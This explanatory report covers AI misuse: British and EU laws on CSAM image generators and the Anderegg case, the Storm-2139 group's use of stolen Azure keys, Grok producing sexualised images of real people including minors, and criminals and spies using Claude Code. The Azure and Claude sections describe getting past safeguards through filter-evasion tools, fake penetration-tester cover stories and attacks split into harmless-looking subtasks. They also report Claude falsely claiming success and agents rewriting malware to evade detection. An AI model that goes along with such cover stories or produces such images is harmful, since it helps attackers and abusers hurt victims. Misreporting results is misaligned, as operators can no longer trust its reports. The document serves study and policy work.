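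Other, less cautious people used the hosted model Grok to make images that appeared to show minors. The Internet Watch Foundation also found AI companion websites that offered sexual conversations with simulated children and could generate criminal images. Members of the public had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. Authorities can shut down such a site or stop it from advertising, even if it runs on a downloaded model.

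### The British offence

AI CSAM was already illegal in Britain, but the models made to produce it were not. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes this gap for England and Wales by making it an offence to:

- make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in helping to create them;
- possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a "CSA image-generator".

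A "thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so the definition is wide enough to cover a small LoRA file as well as a complete model. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The images covered include realistic computer-made pictures (pseudo-photographs) and certain non-photographic images, such as drawings. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates parallel offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland, but the Scottish version excludes non-photographic images.

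People charged with possession have a defence if they received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another defence, which also covers supply, protects people who did not know what they had and had no reason to suspect it. Other defences cover preventing or investigating crime, the work of the intelligence services, and the online safety work of Ofcom, the communications regulator. A website that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know that one of them was an image-generator and promptly removes it after finding out. Model-sharing sites therefore have a strong reason to act on reports, but less reason to search for such models themselves.

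The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. The Act has no general exemption for developers, so their protection depends on the words "made or adapted for use". A general image generator is made for other purposes, even if someone can misuse it. The offence clearly covers a LoRA file trained on photographs of a victim. Courts may find it harder to classify a model adapted for adult pornography that also produces illegal images of children.

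The new offence for the model, in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, was not in force when the Act passed. The official text marks the section as "prospective", meaning it has yet to take effect. Under section 255, the Home Secretary or another Secretary of State must set the start date for England and Wales, while authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own. Until the section takes effect, prosecutors can charge people for the images but not under the new offence for the model.

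In November, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced a separate measure against the spread of images, which requires platforms to remove users as soon as they share abuse material.

### What developers can do before release

Developers can do the most to prevent this before they publish the weights. They can search the training data for known abuse images, which researchers have found by the hundreds in a major dataset used to train image generators. Removing these images is necessary but not enough, because a model that has learned about both children and adult sexual activity may be able to combine them. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping all sexual material out of the training data, though fine-tuning can reintroduce it.

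Developers also need to check whether their precautions work, but this is legally difficult in Britain because a test might produce an illegal image, and the tester would then have committed a crime. According to a UK Parliament document on the bill, developers therefore could not identify when safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked.

The Act's "technology testing defence" is meant to solve this problem by letting the government authorise particular people or organisations to carry out tests that would otherwise be criminal. Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister responsible for the bill in the House of Lords, introduced it in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* for child abuse imagery, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, authorised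 testers could include technology companies and child safety charities, which would examine models before release.

The defence permits testing only once the government has made regulations specifying who may test and for what purpose. According to the government's factsheet, these regulations could allow organisations to possess image generators to study what they can do.

Companies also have no legal duty to test a model before release or to share the results, as the Internet Watch Foundation points out. Testing may help a company find and repair a weakness, but companies can still release models untested.

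### The EU directive

AI CSAM is not illegal in every EU country. An updated directive on child sexual abuse is meant to change this. The version under negotiation in March 2026 would also have criminalised creating, fine-tuning, possessing, distributing or offering models designed to produce it. Negotiators agreed on the directive on June 22, 2026. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) says the directive covers new technological offences and gives prosecutors more time to bring cases. Digital Journal's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026) adds that grooming minors to produce abuse material and paying to watch live-streamed abuse will become punishable.

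A directive sets goals that each EU member state must meet through its own laws, so the June agreement did not immediately make these models illegal across the EU. In October, the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) was still calling for the EU to act.

### United States v. Anderegg

American federal prosecutors have to rely on laws that cover images rather than models. *United States v. Anderegg* tests how far those laws apply when an image shows no real child.

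In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram user to NCMEC who had apparently sent AI-generated abuse images to a minor and had explained in the messages how he made them. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home and devices. Prosecutors allege that he ran an open-weight image generator on his laptop, with added components that extended what it could produce. The Independent, citing a court filing, reported that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of which showed abuse.

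Investigators found Anderegg because he allegedly sent some of the images through Instagram. They might never have learned of the images if he had kept them all to himself.

A grand jury indicted him in May 2024. He faced between five and 70 years in prison if convicted of all four charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*. Citing a 1969 Supreme Court ruling, he argued that he had a right to possess obscene material at home. The district judge agreed, dismissed the possession charge and let the other three stand. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal.

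| Count | Charge | Status after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Producing obscene images of minors | Remains |
| 2 | Distributing them | Remains |
| 3 | Transferring obscene material to a minor under 16 | Remains |
| 4 | Possessing obscene images of minors | Dismissed |

The appeal depended on three Supreme Court decisions, which the judges discuss in the opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that a state can ban the sale of obscene material but can't punish someone merely for having it at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban home possession of sexual images of real children, because the ban protects the children who were abused to make them. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban that covered computer-made images even if they involved no real child and were not obscene.

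Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law that covers only obscene images but applies even if the child in them doesn't exist. Anderegg's case matched neither earlier decision exactly. The images were allegedly obscene, as in *Stanley*, and showed minors, as in *Osborne*, but the government conceded that they depicted no actual child.

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had travelled across state lines, which gave Congress power over them. The judges replied that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly done so too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene material about adults, but the judges found that the decision depended on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

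The government gave four reasons for treating synthetic images like photographs of real abuse. It argued that offenders could use them to groom children, that they might make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that they made it harder to prove that other images were real. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. It had left room for a ban if the government could show a much stronger link between synthetic images and abuse, but the Seventh Circuit judges found that the government had only repeated its old arguments. The judges had misgivings about applying a 2002 decision to current technology, but said that only the Supreme Court could overrule it.

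The ruling protects only the possession, in a person's own home, of obscene images that depict no actual child. It does not protect sending them to anyone, and it leaves the production charge in place, so a person who generates such images at home can still be prosecuted for making them. Obtaining them from someone else is also legally risky. In an opinion filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2026), another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, rejected a similar challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene drawings of children.

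The ruling probably doesn't protect people who use models of known victims either. The Supreme Court said in 2002 that altered pictures of real children affect those children's interests, and it left the ban on such pictures in place. Images from a model trained to reproduce Olivia's likeness would depict a real person, and the government conceded that Anderegg's images did not. The judges did not have to decide such a case, and none of the charges concerned possession of a model.

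Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. They noted that if developers or offenders train models on photographs of real abuse, demand for synthetic images could increase demand for those photographs. That would bring the question closer to *Osborne*, in which the Court allowed a ban to protect children from a market in images of their abuse. The government had not raised this argument, and the judges said the record in Anderegg's case was too limited to settle it.

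## Sexual images from hosted services: Azure OpenAI and Grok

People have also made sexual pictures of real people with hosted image generators, even though a host can filter requests and close accounts. In 2024, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 allegedly did so using stolen API keys and software built to get past the filters on DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X could get such pictures just by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot.

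### The stolen Azure keys

Businesses could use DALL-E through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to generate images that Microsoft prohibits. Its investigators concluded that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Most of what is known about the group responsible comes from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a filing in a civil lawsuit that presents one side's allegations.

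Microsoft does not know how the group got all the keys. Its public statement about the case, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, points to credentials that customers had left exposed online. Programmers sometimes publish code with a key still in it, and thieves use software to search for these keys. At least one defendant also had a history on a site where people trade data from security breaches, so some keys may have come from there.

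Microsoft divides the members of Storm-2139 into three tiers:

- Creators wrote the tools.
- Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price.
- Users made the images, many of which were sexual pictures of celebrities.

With this division of labour, users didn't need programming skill or their own key. Some providers allegedly had similar tools for Google's AI service and those of several other companies, so Microsoft could not have ended the business by securing Azure alone.

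Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images. The company left the celebrities' names, the images and the users' requests out of its filings to avoid spreading them further, so the filings don't show how many people were depicted. Four of the seven users Microsoft sued allegedly made nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities. The other three did not appear to have generated anything that broke Microsoft's rules, and may only have wanted to use an image generator at someone else's expense.

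### Why Azure's safeguards failed

Azure had most of the protections that a hosted service can offer. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from DALL-E's training data. Microsoft accepted only customers who met its criteria, checked requests and results with classifiers, and automatically rewrote requests to make them safer. It also stored requests and images for up to 30 days and searched them for patterns of abuse, which its employees could review.

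Account checks failed because Azure treats anyone with a valid key as the customer. Keys were the default way to log in to most Azure services, although Microsoft advised customers with live products to switch to its identity service or replace their keys regularly. Theft also weakens the response to abuse, because when Microsoft confirms that an account is producing prohibited content, it emails the customer and usually allows time for an explanation, and here the customer was a victim of the theft.

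The stolen keys gave access to the service but did not switch off its filters. Microsoft alleges that the group deliberately built its software to help users get around those filters.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Its later complaint relies on laws against computer intrusion, organised crime, trademark infringement and the circumvention of copyright protection, as well as Virginia state law. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website important to the operation. Such orders stop the alleged conduct while a case continues and do not decide whether the defendants are liable.

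After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, people in the group's online channels began to speculate about who the defendants were. Some blamed one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. The sender of one email claimed that a server passing on stolen access had more than 3,500 users, but the sender may have been a rival with a grudge. Others published the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs. The reaction is better evidence of disruption than of the powerful deterrent Microsoft saw in it, because the people quarrelling were already involved and their messages don't show whether anyone else decided against joining.

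On February 27, 2025, Microsoft filed the proposed complaint naming four people as developers of the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but kept their names private to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. For the same reason, it dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois, but kept the right to bring them again. At the time, Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

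Microsoft asked for damages and a permanent injunction against the defendants. It said its losses were "well over" $5,000, but that figure is the minimum for a claim under the computer intrusion law, not an estimate of the total. Its staff and lawyers had spent months on the case.

### Image editing on X

Grok has its own website and app, and in 2025 it also had an account on X, which has the same owner. Users could mention the account in a reply to anyone's post, and Grok would answer publicly. In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own site. X users increasingly asked the public account to undress people in photographs during the autumn, and especially in December. On December 29 X added a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

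AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that simple, direct requests were enough to get sexual images from Grok. Users needed no stolen keys or special software, and at first they paid nothing, whereas Storm-2139's customers often had to pay a provider.

Outsiders discovered the misuse almost immediately because the results were public. On January 2, 2026, Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning the Grok account and 20,000 images that it had generated for about 8,500 users. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves with an innocent request. Other users then asked Grok for sexualised versions and received them. The images appeared in the replies to the girls' posts, where their friends could see them.

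Only 6% of the images showed a public figure, so Bouchaud concluded that most of them probably depicted ordinary users or minor influencers. The Azure group and people who fine-tuned downloadable deepfake models had mostly targeted celebrities. Grok users needed only one photograph and didn't have to train a model, so people with no public profile were just as easy to target as celebrities.

### Counting the images

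Bouchaud used a Google AI model to classify the 20,000 images by whether they showed a person, how old the person appeared to be and whether the person was in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. The model put 53% of the images in that last category, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar results. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, including some children under five. Most of these people were not in minimal attire, but Bouchaud checked the images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women who were.

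The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American campaign group, set out to estimate the total for all of X. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), it took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly, and used AI to help classify them. It counted 12,995 sexualised images, as a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows. Scaling up is simple:

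12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 65%, and 65% of about 4.62 million is about 3 million.

| | AI Forensics | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 25 to January 1 | December 29 to January 9 |
| Images examined | 20,000 collected from X | 20,000 chosen at random |
| What it counted | People in minimal attire | Sexualised images |
| Share of sample | 53% | 65% |
| Estimated total on X | None | About 3 million |
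| Apparent minors in these images | 30 in the sample, checked by hand | About 101 in the sample, scaled up to 23,338 |

The categories explain part of the difference. An ordinary beach photograph would count as minimal attire but might not count as sexualised, and a clothed person in a sexual pose might count only as sexualised. The periods also differ, because the AI Forensics sample begins four days before X introduced the editing feature. AI Forensics made no estimate for the whole site and warned against generalising beyond the images it had collected.

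Each image in the Center's sample represents about 231 images on X. The sampling error for the total of 3 million is only about 1% in either direction. The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on about 101 images, and the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Errors in judging age could matter more, since the estimate would fall by about half if 50 of those images actually showed young adults.

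The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center's figure for women was close, at almost two million. Its total of 3 million is higher in large part because it also counted men and children and covered 11 days, while the newspaper covered nine.

Neither large number measures how many people had their pictures altered against their will. As Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes, the Center did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. Its total could include images of invented people and of users who edited their own pictures. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), overstates the finding by calling all 3 million images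 non-consensual.

The 23,000 images of apparent minors are not a count of illegal images either, because whether a sexualised picture of a child is criminal depends on its content and on the country. By mid-January, Australia's online safety regulator had reviewed some reports for possible child exploitation and found that none met its legal threshold. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, however, treats the 23,000 images as confirmed child sexual abuse material.

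Bouchaud's evidence about consent is more direct but covers fewer cases. Nearly all the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. This figure includes ordinary questions to Grok, since not all of the 50,000 posts requested images. AI Forensics originally counted about a quarter or more as image requests, but later described all 50,000 that way. The individual exchanges with teenagers are clearer evidence of abuse.

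Even with these uncertainties, Grok produced far more images than were alleged in the Azure case. Microsoft alleged thousands of harmful images. At the Center's estimated rate of 190 a minute, Grok would have posted 5,000 sexualised images in less than half an hour, though many of them were probably less explicit than the Azure ones.

### The restrictions of January 9 and 14

On January 9 X limited image generation through the public Grok account to paying subscribers. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and made virtually all of them afterwards. If they had kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by more than three-quarters, but subscribers could still request the same pictures as before. AI Forensics objected that X had made money from the feature instead of removing it. The change did have some value as a safeguard, because payment details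 make abusive users easier to identify.

The second restriction limited the images themselves. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that on January 14 X said it would no longer let Grok "edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

These measures made a clear difference on X. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to less than 10% by January 13 and 14. It took that measurement too early for the second announcement to explain the whole fall. X may have introduced its filters before announcing them, or paying subscribers may have asked for different pictures.

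Removing existing images took longer. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. After X deleted a post, anyone with the image's direct web address could still open it.

Grok's own website and app remained much more permissive. They could produce full nudity and sexual acts, well beyond most of what Grok had posted on X. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 users' conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content involved nudity or sex. Some of it appeared to show minors, and the group reported this to the French authorities. The group did not present the conversations as a random sample, so we can't infer from them what most people used Grok for. On January 20 Grok could still generate sexualised images of people.

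Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced the new limits and found a similar gap. According to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, the public account had improved, but the chatbot still made sexualised pictures, even when reporters told it that the people depicted had not consented or would feel humiliated.

In June, Grok's site still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), which describes a WIRED investigation. But researchers said that filters added since January had reduced the number of images undressing real people. Outsiders can't check that reduction as easily as they could on X, because the site and app don't automatically publish the images people make.

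### xAI's defence

Musk mainly argued that users are responsible for what they ask Grok to make. On January 3 he wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. xAI's terms also make users responsible for the output, and X applies the same rules to AI-generated posts as to others. Patrick O'Donovan, the Irish communications minister, agreed that users were to blame, not X.

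This argument has some merit. A person who asks for a sexual picture of a stranger has chosen to do harm, and from February 6, 2026, it was a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without consent or to ask for one. Many lawful tools can also alter photographs. X greatly reduced the problem on its own site within about two weeks of the scandal breaking. Senator Ted Cruz, a sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, called the images a clear violation of the law but was encouraged by the company's response.

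But xAI had much more control over the result than the maker of an ordinary photo editor has. Its model created the image, and the Grok account published it on X, which has the same owner. AI Forensics argues that the company could have foreseen the misuse because people were using the feature as designed. The fall to below 10% also suggests that effective limits were technically possible and that X could have introduced them before December 29.

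The company appears to have prepared poorly. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. None of X's three annual risk reports under EU law assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The reports did identify generative AI as a general source of risk, and X had tools to detect known abuse images, but not new ones generated by Grok.

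In its early public response, X also focused on illegal images of children and said little about images of adults. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* counted at least 30 posts on January 7 and 8 in which Musk celebrated Grok's popularity and features.

### The investigations

On January 10, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia restricted access the next day. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on January 14, after Governor Gavin Newsom called for one. The British and European inquiries mainly concern X, and they show how long it takes to apply laws written for social networks to an AI model.

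Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom called X's new restrictions a "welcome development" but kept the case open. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok themselves, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers images that users share with one another on X. The Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, but if the images are pornographic, the provider must check users' ages. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's own service, but was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks. On the same day, Britain's data protection regulator,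 the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into whether X and xAI had handled personal data lawfully.

When Ofcom last updated its case page, on October 14, it had not decided whether X had broken the law. It had discovered that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that this fault, which X had fixed, was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside its assessment of X's child-safety duties, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. It planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

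The European Commission ordered X on January 8 to keep its documents about Grok and opened a formal investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The case was still undecided on December 3, when Vergnolle argued that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving built-in services out of their risk reports. A decision on that point would affect any social network that adds an image generator. It might not cover Grok's own website and app, which AI Forensics considered outside the Act.

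An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools also took effect in the first week of December. The ban is part of the AI Act, which regulates AI systems wherever people use them, so it could apply to Grok's own service as well as to X. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule before it had enforced its existing ones.

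## Claude used for extortion and espionage

Claude is a hosted model like Grok, so Anthropic can see what customers ask it to do and can close their accounts. In August 2025, November 2025 and September 2026, the company published reports on criminals and spies who had used Claude to break into computer networks. Several of these attackers used Claude Code, an agent that writes programs and runs commands, so they could give it a goal instead of asking for advice at every step. Anthropic labels each group "GTG", for "generative threat group", followed by a number.

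### The extortion of 17 organisations

In mid-2025 a criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions, government bodies and a defence contractor. The stolen files contained patient records, bank details and social security numbers.

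Claude scanned thousands of systems for ways in, helped during the break-ins and sorted the data the criminal stole. It also used the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted their own financial figures. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, but were sometimes higher. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

In a file of standing instructions that guided Claude Code throughout, the criminal falsely claimed to be testing networks' security under official contracts.

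Anthropic has been inconsistent about how much of the work Claude did. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. In November the company wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop". The examples in the August report can't show which account is right, because Anthropic's staff wrote them as simulations of the real exchanges.

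Investigators discovered GTG-2002 through what Anthropic calls "ad hoc threat hunting", which means searching for misuse without waiting for an automatic alert. They used the same method to find a Chinese group that had used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Automatic checks worked better when they had known details to match. In October 2024, these checks banned two accounts of a North Korean hacking group before it had sent any requests, because it was using internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to it. The group then abandoned its other two accounts.

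Anthropic banned GTG-2002's accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity, which suggests that its existing ones had missed it.

### Ransomware for $400 to $1,200

Someone in Britain known as GTG-5004 used Claude to write ransomware and sold it on criminal forums from at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

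Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written the encryption, or the parts that evade security products, without Claude. That would be a large uplift for the seller and an exception to what Hughes and colleagues found on cybercrime forums, where beginners gained little from AI coding tools. The uplift for buyers was probably much smaller, because they could already get malware at similar prices, such as the $399 worm that Lin and colleagues had seen.

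Anthropic gives no sales figures for the ransomware, identifies no victims and describes no jailbreak. The seller told forum members that the products were "for educational and research use only", but there is no evidence that the seller told Claude the same thing. Anthropic closed the account and added ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

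In September 2025 Anthropic detected a much larger operation, which it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them, though some press accounts reported that 30 organisations were breached.

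The operators had built software that divided an attack into tasks, passed these to many copies of Claude Code and kept track of the results. After a person entered a target, Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported back. If the person approved, Claude tried to break in. If it succeeded, it searched for data and sorted what it found by value to an intelligence service. People also had to approve the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that each campaign required perhaps four to six such decisions.

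Two examples show how the time was split.

| Task | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

If the operator's short times are paired with the AI's short times, and long times with long, the operator contributed about 3 to 5% of the total time. Anthropic estimates that overall, AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people did the rest.

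That estimate covers only the running of the attacks. In CyberScoop's *China's ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said that people had built the software, which was the hardest part. The percentage would be lower if it included their work. It also depends on whether one counts tasks, hours or difficulty, and Anthropic has not published its method. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside researchers soon disputed the figure.

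Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress another estimate in December 2025. His testimony, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), puts the work that Claude did for a single operator at that of a ten-person team. The two estimates are related. If one person does a share h of the work, the whole job is worth 1/h people:

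- With h = 10%, the job is worth 10 people.
- With h = 20%, it is worth 5.

Ten people therefore corresponds to the top of Anthropic's range. Graham called the estimate preliminary.

Anthropic's summary first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is still faster than any person could work.

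### The attribution to China

Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence, since other people keep them and a careful impostor could imitate them. The technical evidence should be stronger, but Anthropic has not made it public.

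Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use a hosted American model when they could run their own without being watched. She suggested they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham offered the simpler explanation that American models were the best available. He credited this lead partly to limits on China's access to advanced chips, and urged Congress to keep those limits. His explanation is plausible, but it supports a policy that Anthropic had been campaigning for.

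### A cover story that Claude could not check

GTG-1002's operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

The first claim is hard to check because many people who make it are telling the truth. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. These testers use the same methods as criminals and often the same free tools, including many of those that GTG-1002 connected to Claude. Their work is lawful because the client has given permission, but a model with access only to the conversation can't confirm this, since a user can invent a contract or a job title.

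The group divided the attack among copies of Claude, which removed most of the remaining clues. Each copy handled one part without the context of the rest. The group also spread the parts over many accounts and routed its traffic through a network that disguised where it came from.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that any request to find weaknesses should raise an immediate flag, because the person asking might want to exploit them. Refusing all such requests would make Claude useless to the people who repair the weaknesses, while only flagging them for review would leave Anthropic's staff to sort through many honest requests to find the few malicious ones.

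A provider can instead verify security firms before giving them fuller access, so that the check applies to the account rather than the conversation. By 2026 some criminal groups were trying to get around this by reaching restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and programs for trusted users.

### How monitoring caught the campaign

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. Anthropic's automatic systems include classifiers and rules that search for known patterns, and one of them raised an alert that led to a human investigation. The sustained activity made the group easier to detect. Investigators could also link accounts and conversations, which no single copy of Claude could do.

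Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, so some may have stayed open for more than three weeks after the first attack. When Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long, Graham cited the disguised traffic, the divided tasks and the false story.

The bans came too late for the organisations that GTG-1002 had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to those systems, so they could continue spying without Claude. The company notified affected organisations, shared information with the authorities and improved its classifiers for cyber misuse.

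### Claude's errors

Claude's mistakes limited the campaign. It reported passwords that did not work, presented public information as secret, and sometimes reported success when it had failed. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

It is unknown how much time the attackers lost to Claude's errors. Some errors are easy to catch, since software can test whether a password works, but deciding whether a document is really secret takes more judgement. The campaign used no attack methods new to security specialists, so Claude mainly gave it speed and scale.

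### What had changed by September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, several unconnected groups were running agents much as GTG-1002 had. Some had built their own software to direct the agents, while others had downloaded similar free programs.

They had also found ways to deal with false results. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that extorted money from companies, had its agents' findings retested before adding them to a report. GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist, used several AI models to check one another's findings. These checks reduced the work that Claude's errors had created for people in 2025.

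GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports that link it to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took a particular interest in military drones. The group:

- copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office;
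- stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built;
- took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency;
- broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi, in order to reach guests connected with Ukraine.

GTG-20006's most important innovation was using agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, to rewrite it until they no longer did. Security companies usually respond to a malicious program by updating their products to detect it, which forces the attacker to write a new version. Anthropic argues that attackers could now, "at least in theory", evade new detection rules faster than defenders can write them. It doesn't report how long each rewrite took or how often one succeeded.

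The person running these agents mainly adjusted the agents' written instructions, but Anthropic cites GTG-20006 as an example of an operation in which a human chose every target.

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. One of them collected 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. The group used credentials like these to enter companies' systems, then told Claude in general terms what it wanted. The criminals often did not understand the network they had entered and left the details to Claude.

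The results were much more serious than those recorded for GTG-1002. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. They also reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. Another member broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That criminal then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

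Speed is the best-documented change. In one break-in, the group went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. GTG-1002 had also worked fast, but it was a well-resourced state group that had to build its own software first.

Anthropic goes further and concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", but its cases support this less well. GTG-20006 appears to work for a state, and ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before. A third group, GTG-10007, included two Chinese computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The strongest case is GTG-50029, who worked alone and gained access to at least 14 of 42 European political parties, media outlets and other targets. But Anthropic doesn't establish what this person could have done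 without AI.

Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomous agents let one person attack more targets at lower cost, but the damage depends on which targets the person chooses and what is stored there.

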